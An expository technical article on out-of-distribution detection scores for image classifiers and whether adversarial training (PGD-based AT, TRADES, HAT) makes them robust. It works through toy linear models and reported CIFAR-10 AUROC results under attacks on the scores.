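# Do adversarially trained classifiers make out-of-distribution detection scores robust?

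## Detection scores, adversarial training and attacks on a detector

An image classifier assigns every image it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, will therefore also put a handwritten digit into one of those ten classes, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to catch such images before anyone relies on the label. An in-distribution image comes from the same distribution as the training set, while an OOD image, or outlier, comes from outside it and usually shows something for which the classifier has no class.

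Many detectors need no training of their own. They compute a single number, called a post-hoc score, from the outputs or internal features of a trained classifier and reject the image if the score falls below a threshold. This often works well on unaltered photographs but fails when someone changes the image on purpose. A shift of a few brightness levels per pixel, too small to alter what a person sees, can raise an outlier's score above the threshold or push a legitimate image's score below it. The labels that classifiers predict have the same weakness, and the standard remedy is adversarial training, which replaces the training images with worst-case perturbed versions of themselves. Applying this remedy to detection only requires replacing the backbone, the network that supplies the score's inputs, with an adversarially trained one, while the score formula stays the same.

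### From a classifier's output to a decision

For an image $x$, let $z$ be the features in the last layer before the output, and let $f$ be the logits, the raw output with one number $f_c$ per class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. A score $s(x)$ is computed from one or more of these quantities. The detector accepts $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Its operator can choose the threshold $\tau$ so that a large share of known in-distribution images, say 95%, pass. In the formulas that follow, a larger score means "more in-distribution", but papers differ on the sign. In *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), a large score indicates an outlier.

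The baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

It relies on the tendency of classifiers to spread their probability more widely on unfamiliar images. Softmax throws some information away, though, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps it:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

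The energy score is a smooth version of the largest logit. Two images with logits (5, 0, 0) and (8, 3, 3) both have an MSP of about 0.99, but their energy scores are 5.01 and 8.01.

Generalised entropy (GEN), which Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, introduced, goes back to the probabilities but uses more of them than the largest. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, keep the top $M$, and compute

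$$s_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m^{\gamma}(1-p_m)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The score is highest, at zero, when one class has all the probability. A small $\gamma$ makes it very sensitive to slight departures from this. Liu and colleagues propose $\gamma = 0.1$, according to DEEL-AI's *Generalized Entropy*, the documentation page of a detection toolbox. At that value, a class with probability 0.01 contributes 0.63 to the sum, and a class with probability 0.5 contributes only a little more, 0.87. In Shannon entropy, the same two classes contribute 0.05 and 0.35. If two images in a ten-class problem both have a top probability of 0.90, but one has the remaining 0.10 on a single class and the other has it spread evenly over nine, MSP gives them the same score. GEN gives −1.57 to the first and −6.52 to the second. The truncation to $M$ classes matters when there are hundreds of classes,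 because random variation among the many tiny probabilities would otherwise dominate the sum.

Two further scores measure distance in feature space. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, give them as follows. Compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class $k$ over the training set, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share. The Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features to class $k$ is then

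$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x) = -\min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction, so that a deviation counts for more where training features vary little. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) adds one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to all the training features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it:

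$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k \left[\text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)\right]$$

Directions in which the classes do not differ add about the same amount to both distances, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The difference indicates whether the image is closer to some class than to the training data in general.

OpenMax replaces the softmax layer. For each class, it takes the training images whose outputs are farthest from the class's average output and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to their distances. If a test image is unusually far from the averages of its leading classes, OpenMax reduces its logits for those classes and assigns the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. A high probability for that class marks the image as an outlier. Like the two distance scores, OpenMax needs the training data for its fit, while MSP, energy and GEN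 need only the network's output.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the image, chosen to do the most damage within a budget $\varepsilon$. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets every pixel value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, each independently of the others. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a damaging $\delta$. Against a classifier with loss $L$, weights $\theta$ and true label $y$, it repeats

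$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)$$

At each step, the attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips back ($\Pi_\varepsilon$) any change that exceeds the budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, $\alpha$ is 2/255, which is large enough for the ten steps to move a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other.

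Such a search could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, and so that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand them too.

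The same paper wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum chooses the weights that minimize the loss under that attack. For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights with a gradient step on the perturbed images and their correct labels. All the images come from $D_{\text{in}}$, the in-distribution data.

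### What robustness costs, and two ways to pay less

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 95.3% for an ordinarily trained wide residual network and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 47.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. The drop in clean accuracy matters for detection because classifiers with better clean accuracy tend to be better outlier detectors.

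Zhang and colleagues explained the cost by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attack can change their predicted label. Reducing one error can increase the other. In their toy example, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its error under attack is 100% because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with the opposite label. A classifier that gives every point the same label is useless, but it is more robust because its error is 50%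 with or without an attack.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\text{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, trains the classifier to label the clean image correctly. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalize changes in the output when the image is perturbed, whether or not that output is correct. Standard adversarial training combines the two goals by training the classifier to label the perturbed image correctly. Separating them lets researchers adjust the weight on stability. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Clean accuracy barely changed on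 MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits.

Some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training looks avoidable. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary needlessly far from the images in certain adversarial directions. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and attributes the trade-off partly to it. Robustness within the perturbation budget requires a margin of only $\varepsilon$, and any margin beyond that takes up space that may belong to another class.

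Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

$$\kappa \cdot \text{CE}\big(p(x+2\delta), \tilde y\big), \qquad \tilde y = \text{the label that a standard network gives to } x+\delta$$

Suppose $x$ is a cat and $\delta$ is a perturbation that pushes it towards "dog". A standard network, trained without any defence, will usually label $x+\delta$ a dog. HAT then doubles the perturbation and trains the new network to output "dog" at $x+2\delta$, while the stability term still penalises changes in the output up to $x+\delta$. Together, the two terms place the boundary between one and two perturbation budgets from $x$, which is between 8/255 and 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. If the standard network still labels $x+\delta$ a cat, the helper label is correct and nothing pulls the boundary closer to $x$. According to Lyons Keenan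 and colleagues, HAT keeps roughly the robust accuracy of TRADES and improves the balance with clean accuracy, but every method that raises robust accuracy still significantly reduces clean accuracy.

### Three attacks on the score

An attacker can defeat the detector without changing the predicted class by targeting the score $s(x)$ directly. PGD works just as well for this when the gradient of the score replaces the gradient of the classification loss, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data*. The classification loss would be an odd target for an outlier anyway, since none of the available labels is right.

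An outlier attack perturbs only outliers and maximises their scores, so that the detector accepts them as in-distribution. Against MSP, this means driving the output towards a single class. An in-distribution attack perturbs only in-distribution images and minimises their scores, which for MSP means flattening the output towards the uniform distribution, and so produces false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog makes its camera input unfamiliar. An outlier attack would keep the car from slowing down, while an in-distribution attack would make it treat a normal road as an anomaly.

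A double attack perturbs both in-distribution images and outliers, which makes it the hardest setting for the detector. Detection depends on the order of the scores. Suppose an in-distribution image scores 6 points above an outlier, and the budget lets an attacker move any score by up to 4. Raising the outlier's score by 4 or lowering the in-distribution image's score by 4 still leaves a gap of 2, but doing both closes 8 points and reverses the order. A pair of images therefore needs twice the gap to survive a double attack as it needs against either single attack, and in this sense Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the budget as effectively doubled. They also concede that attacking only one side is the more reasonable test in practice. A double attack requires the attacker to control every image that reaches the system, which is a strong assumption.

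### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures summarise how well a score separates in-distribution images from outliers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, so lower is better.

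Five images are enough to work both out by hand. Three are in-distribution (A, B, C) and two are outliers (D, E). The attacker can again move any score by up to 4 points.

| Image | Clean | Outlier attack | In-distribution attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in-distribution) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B (in-distribution) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C (in-distribution) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| D (outlier) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
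| E (outlier) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| FPR95 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The in-distribution images and outliers form six pairs. On clean images, only C against D is ordered wrongly, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. After the outlier attack, only A and B against E are still ordered correctly, so AUROC falls to 2/6. The double attack reverses all six pairs. For FPR95 with three in-distribution images, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must be the lowest in-distribution score. On clean images that is 5, and D passes while E does not. The in-distribution attack lowers the threshold to 1, and both outliers pass. An operator who had already fixed the threshold at 5 would instead reject B and C.

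An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked score ranks images worse than chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to score a vision transformer with ordinary training, taking CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Averaged over eight outlier datasets, its AUROC was 0.995 on clean images and 0.000 under a double attack at 8/255. Reversing the sign of the score would not fix this detector, because it would then fail on clean images, and an attacker who knew of the reversal could push the score the other way.

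A detector that seems good by AUROC can still have a high FPR95. Liu and colleagues tested GEN on a transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On the difficult outlier set ImageNet-O, the AUROC was 0.84, but the FPR95 was 54%, meaning that the detector accepted more than half of the outliers as in-distribution.

### The gap between the training objective and the detector's task

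Adversarial training constrains some scores directly, at least near the training images. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the worst loss that any permitted perturbation of $x$ can produce is 0.1, then the correct class keeps a probability of at least $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.90, under every such perturbation, and MSP cannot fall below that either. An in-distribution attack can therefore do little to lower MSP on this image. This argument covers only images with a small worst-case loss, and many test images do not have one if an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies about half of them correctly under attack. The argument also does not extend to the energy score, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy score without changing the cross-entropy.

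There is no such argument for outliers, because the min-max objective averages over $D_{\text{in}}$ and contains no term for any other image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite this, along with the lost clean accuracy, as a reason why adversarial training on in-distribution images cannot suffice, and they favour methods that also train on sample outliers (outlier exposure). However, the same weights process every image, so features that change little around a photograph of a horse may also change little around a handwritten digit. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment. Even if an outlier's score were stable, the detector would accept the outlier without any attack if that score were high.

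## Small models of what adversarial training protects

In a linear model, training that protects in-distribution images also protects outliers, and simple arithmetic shows how much protection it gives and what is lost in exchange. The example below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose each image has 101 numerical features, and an attacker can change every one of them by up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$. One strong feature averages 1 on in-distribution images and 0 on outliers. The other hundred are weak, each averaging 0.2 on in-distribution images and 0 on outliers. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard score adds up all 101 features, while the robust score uses only the strong one.

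Both scores have the form $s(x) = w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds the weight of each feature. To raise such a score as far as possible, the attacker pushes every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Now draw a random in-distribution image and a random outlier. The difference between their scores is Gaussian. Its mean is $w\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ holds the gap in each feature's average, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$, because both images bring their own noise. If the attacker perturbs $k$ of the two images, then

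$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta - k\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the standard score, the gap is $1 + 100\times0.2 = 21$, the noise is $\sqrt{202}\approx14.2$, and the attacker can shift the score by $0.25\times101 = 25.25$. The corresponding numbers for the robust score are 1, 1.41 and 0.25.

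| | Standard score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ($k=0$) | Φ(21/14.2) = 0.93 | Φ(1/1.41) = 0.76 |
| Outlier attack ($k=1$) | Φ(−4.25/14.2) = 0.38 | Φ(0.75/1.41) = 0.70 |
| Double attack ($k=2$) | Φ(−29.5/14.2) = 0.02 | Φ(0.5/1.41) = 0.64 |

An in-distribution attack gives the same result as an outlier attack. All these figures are exact worst cases. For a deep network, PGD may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the AUROC under PGD is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, as *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out.

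The standard score does well on clean images because the noise in a hundred weak features partly cancels. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of features, while the total gap grows in proportion to the number. The attacker's shift also grows in proportion to the number of features. Each weak feature adds 0.2 to the gap but lets the attacker shift the score by 0.25, so a single attack more than cancels what the feature adds.

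Reweighting the features does not make the standard score robust. Weighting each feature by its gap gives the best clean AUROC of any linear score, 0.94, but the AUROC falls to 0.47 under an outlier attack and 0.04 under a double attack. The best weights against an attack are proportional to $\max(0, \Delta_i - k\varepsilon)$, which at this budget leaves only the strong feature. The weak features are worth keeping at smaller budgets. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.12, even the plain sum beats the robust score under a single attack.

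### Where the example comes from

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model to study classification. The labels are +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and many weak features each follow a normal distribution whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label, by $\eta$. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta$ can make every weak feature look as if it came from the opposite class, and the classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%.

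They proved that this trade-off holds for every classifier in their model. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. They also proved that adversarially training a linear classifier (a support vector machine) makes it rely on the strong feature, so its accuracy is $p$ with or without an attack, for any budget below 1. Linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved similarly. The standard one put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, and the robust one did not.

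One could object that performance in such models depends too much on weak features. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the setup of Tsipras and colleagues somewhat misleading because it suggests that non-robust features alone are enough for optimal accuracy. It offers a variant in which the best classifier needs both robust and non-robust features. A milder version of the objection applies to the detection example, because the weak features alone reach a clean AUROC of 0.92.

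Extending the example from classification to detection also requires assuming that the strong feature separates the known classes from outliers. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, because it favours features that separate the known classes from each other under attack. If the strong feature averaged 1 on outliers as well, the robust score would be no better than chance on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.5.

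### The same shift everywhere, and its price

The attacker's shift, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, does not depend on the input $x$, so training that reduces a linear score's sensitivity at training images reduces it equally at outliers, even if the training set contains no outliers. Dividing every weight by 100 would shrink both the shift and the gap and leave the AUROC unchanged, so robustness depends on the ratio of the shift to the gap. Dropping the weak features reduces that ratio from 1.2 to 0.25.

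Dropping the weak features loses the information in them, which accounts for the whole fall in clean AUROC from 0.93 to 0.76. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about accuracy in the models it analyses, where the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and its size depends on how useful they were. If the weak features in the detection example had a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.2, even the best clean weighting would reach an AUROC of only 0.765, and dropping them would barely lower it.

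In real networks, robust and non-robust features respond to entangled patterns, according to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). A non-robust feature might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the shape of the whole dog, including the nose. Adversarial training may therefore be unable to remove the non-robust feature and leave the robust one intact, although it does so in the example.

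### Why a deep network gives no such guarantee

An attacker with a small budget $\varepsilon$ can shift a deep network's score by up to approximately $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_1$. The gradient replaces the linear model's fixed weights and varies from one image to another. Low sensitivity around the training images is therefore not enough for the linear argument, which requires low sensitivity everywhere.

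A Lipschitz constant is a global limit on sensitivity, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the constant of the linear score is $\|w\|_1$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that a network built from standard layers other than attention also has a finite constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, but this is typically too large to guarantee much. Adversarial training does not guarantee a useful global limit either. It reduces the loss in small regions around the training samples, and it does not fully control the loss even there, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation.

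A score with one input is enough to show the problem:

$$s(x) = -x + c\,\max(0, x-3)$$

Let all in-distribution images lie between 0 and 1, and let the budget again be 0.25. Adversarial training then never evaluates the score beyond 1.25, so every value of $c$ gives the same training loss. An outlier at $x=3$ scores −3 for any $c$, and in-distribution images score between −1 and 0, so detection on clean images is perfect. If $c=0$, the score is linear and an attacker can raise the outlier's score only to −2.75. If $c=20$, moving the outlier to 3.25 raises its score to 1.75, above every in-distribution image.

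This shows that a network could be stable on its training data and fragile elsewhere, but not that training produces such networks. There is some evidence that protection weakens with distance from the training data. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019; not the TRADES group) attacked the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and measured how far each test image lay from its five nearest training images in feature space. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed more often on the more distant images.

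Their most striking result came from lowering the contrast of MNIST digits. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.7 and adding 0.15 greys the background but leaves the digit easy to read. Clean accuracy stayed at 98%, but the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 99.95%, even though they had cut the budget from 0.3 to 0.21 to match the lower contrast. These attacks changed the predicted class of digits, not the detection score of outliers, so they bear on the question only indirectly. Still, if a grey background is enough to remove the protection, it would be rash to assume that the protection extends to photographs of entirely different things.

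*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) provides evidence against the idea that networks always become much steeper away from their data. In small fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a one-dimensional relative of MNIST, lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant barely changed at out-of-distribution points. But such a bound reflects only the steepest slope among the sampled points, and the networks were not adversarially trained.

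Another option is to build the global limit into the network. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) trained detectors whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures the total size of a perturbation across the image. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can then move a score by at most $\varepsilon$. Shifting the two groups of scores towards each other by a combined $2\varepsilon$ therefore gives a lower bound on the AUROC under a double attack, as in the linear model. Conventional networks were much steeper, with the largest gradient at a training point ranging from about 27 to 1,421 across five two-dimensional datasets.

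The guarantee is of limited use if the score barely separates in-distribution data from outliers without an attack. With one CIFAR-10 class as in-distribution data and the other nine as outliers, the 1-Lipschitz detectors had an average clean AUROC of 0.574 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.531 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 8/255. On MNIST, the same figures were 0.955 and 0.932. An $\ell_2$ budget of 8/255 is far smaller than one that lets every pixel change by 8/255.

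### Two models in the plane

With two-dimensional data, researchers can draw the whole region that a detector accepts. In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues represented each class as a rectangular block of points in the plane and trained a classifier adversarially on them without outliers. They then computed MSP across the plane and applied a threshold. They judged the boundary less effective than that of their own detector, which trains on outliers, and attributed the difference to the lack of outliers in training.

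This is the right training setup for the question, but the pictured comparison omits an ordinary classifier scored with MSP on the same blocks, so we cannot tell from it whether adversarial training improved the backbone. It also lacks an AUROC under attack.

However, MSP may fail to detect some outliers here. With two classes, it equals $1/(1+e^{-|m|})$, where $m$ is the difference between the logits. If the classifier is linear, $|m|$ grows with distance from the class boundary, so an outlier farther from the boundary than the training data gets a higher MSP. Adversarial training can move the boundary away from the data, but MSP still increases with distance beyond the data.

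Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared four training schemes on a different layout. One class fills the square with $x$ from 0 to 3 and $y$ from 1.5 to 4.5, and the other fills its mirror image through the origin. The outliers fill two squares, at the upper left and lower right, where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are between 4 and 7. An attack can shift each coordinate by up to 1.5, which is small enough that a perfect classifier and detector exist even under a double attack. For each scheme, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 points from each class and 1,000 outliers, and set the MSP threshold at 0.9.

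The network trained without attacks classified and detected clean points perfectly, but perturbations could push some points across both the classification and detection boundaries. Adding attacks on in-distribution points made the network robust to those attacks, yet some perturbed outliers still passed as in-distribution. Training with attacks on outliers alone made it robust to those attacks but not to attacks on in-distribution points. Only the network trained on both kinds of attack was robust to both.

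Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training for classification is insufficient for robust detection. The relevant network is less direct evidence for this than it seems, because all four training schemes included outlier exposure. Even the network trained with attacks only on in-distribution points also learned to give uniform probabilities on clean outliers. It still failed despite this additional training, but the outlier exposure may have affected how it failed. Confidence has to rise somewhere between the outliers and the classes, and this training did not stop it from rising within reach of an attack. The experiment does not show how a network would behave without the outlier term.

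Their coordinates allow a rough calculation of what could happen. The regions that perturbed points of the two classes can reach meet along the line $y=0$, so this is the only straight boundary that classifies all of them correctly. If the logits are linear, MSP then depends only on $|y|$. In-distribution points have $|y|$ between 1.5 and 4.5, while outliers have $|y|$ between 4 and 7. The detector would rank almost every outlier as more in-distribution than the real data, for a clean AUROC of about 0.01. Now slide the outlier squares vertically until they are centred on the boundary, and leave the classifier alone:

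| Position of outliers | Clean AUROC | Outlier attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original squares | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred on the boundary | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The calculation assumes a straight boundary, and a network with hidden layers could bend it away from the data. Even so, the same robust classifier can look very bad or quite good at detection depending on where the two squares are placed. A toy model can refute a universal claim, such as that robust classification always brings robust detection, with one counterexample, and it can show that a mechanism is possible. It cannot show how often real outliers fall near a class boundary or far behind a class, or how steep a trained network is at those points. These depend on the particular photographs and networks, such as the CIFAR-10 classifiers on which Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured lower clean AUROC but better detection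 under double attack than with an ordinary transformer.

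## Four scores on adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this test on real photographs. They adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 without showing them any outliers, then computed four post-hoc scores from each classifier and attacked the scores directly. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, their best such classifier had an AUROC of 0.368 under a double attack. Newer detectors do much better. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports 0.801 on the same pair for a detector that also trains on synthetic outlier features. The 2022 experiment is still useful because it isolates what the backbone contributes.

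The four scores were MSP, Mahalanobis distance (MD), relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and OpenMax. The robust backbones were trained with either standard adversarial training (AT) or its helper-based variant HAT, both at a budget of 8/255. The outliers came from eight datasets: MNIST digits, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN), Birds, Flowers, and COIL-100, a library of object images. An ordinary vision transformer (ViT) was the undefended reference. The attack on the AT and HAT scores was PGD with ten steps and one random start.

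### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the eight outlier datasets.

| Backbone and score | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ViT, MD | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ViT, RMD | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| ViT, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| AT, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
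| AT, MD | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
| AT, RMD | 0.836 | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.151 |
| AT, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| HAT, MD | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| HAT, RMD | 0.878 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.258 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |

With HAT, all four scores stay above 0.5 under either single attack, so outliers remain partly detectable. OpenMax does best. With AT, every score falls below chance when the attacker perturbs in-distribution images, and three of the four stay barely above it when the attacker perturbs outliers. Under a double attack, every score does worse than chance on every backbone.

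Even the best of these detectors would be a poor filter. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not report FPR95, but assuming that both groups of scores are Gaussian with equal spread gives a rough estimate. At that threshold, the detector with a clean AUROC of 0.821 would let through about 63% of clean outliers. Under an outlier attack, its AUROC falls to 0.648 and it would let through about 87% of perturbed outliers.

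The training objective never covers outliers, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that AT is robust only on in-distribution data. If so, attacking the outliers should do much more damage than attacking the in-distribution images. In the table, it does slightly more damage with MSP and less with the other three scores, for both AT and HAT. On these datasets, the protection is about equally weak for both kinds of image.

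### Smaller shifts, but also a smaller gap

Under the double attack, MSP has an AUROC of 0.174 on AT, compared with 0.002 on the transformer. Much of that gain does not reflect better detection, because any change that makes the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap more on clean data also makes it harder for an attacker to rank them in exactly the wrong order. In the extreme case, a detector that gave every image the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack.

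The linear model of the previous section offers a way to separate the two effects. In that model, AUROC is $\Phi(q)$, where $q$ is the gap between the groups minus the attacker's shift, both measured in standard deviations of the score difference. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the clean AUROC therefore gives the gap, and the drop in $q$ under each single attack gives that attack's shift. If the two shifts simply add up, the double attack should give

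$$q_{\text{double}} = q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}} - q_{\text{clean}}$$

For AT with MSP, the three values on the right are −0.095, −0.146 and 0.628. The result is −0.87, which gives a predicted AUROC of 0.19, close to the reported 0.174.

| Backbone and score | Clean gap | Shift, in-distribution attack | Shift, outlier attack | Both shifts ÷ gap | Double attack, predicted | Double attack, reported |
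|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 1.96 | 2.09 | 2.91 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| AT, MSP | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 0.19 | 0.174 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| ViT, OpenMax | 2.14 | 2.54 | 2.69 | 2.4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| AT, OpenMax | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 2.1 | 0.18 | 0.208 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.415 |

The prediction is within 0.04 of the reported value for all twelve rows of the CIFAR-10 table. This is surprisingly accurate, because the formula treats an average over eight datasets as a single pair of Gaussians.

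With MSP, the attacker's shifts and the clean gap are both roughly a third as large on AT as on the transformer, so the ratio of shifts to gap hardly changes. HAT reduces the shifts a little further and keeps more of the gap, so its ratio is clearly lower. A detector needs a ratio below 1 to keep its AUROC above 0.5 under a double attack, and HAT with OpenMax comes closest at 1.3.

### The training recipe and the score

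HAT beats AT in all 32 comparisons at 8/255 (four scores, four conditions, two in-distribution datasets). This is consistent with Azizmalayeri and colleagues' reason for including HAT, which was its better balance between accuracy and robustness. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the helper term, because HAT also uses a stability term that AT lacks. Other details may differ too, since they trained each baseline by the guidelines of its original paper.

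On CIFAR-10, the training recipe affects AUROC more than the choice of score. Replacing AT with HAT under OpenMax raises AUROC by at least 0.14 in each attacked condition. Replacing MSP with OpenMax on HAT raises it by 0.05 to 0.10.

RMD has the highest clean AUROC on both robust backbones but is the weakest of the four scores under a double attack. One possible reason is that RMD is the difference between two distances. Perturbing an outlier can reduce its distance to the nearest class and increase its distance to the training data as a whole, and both changes raise the score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

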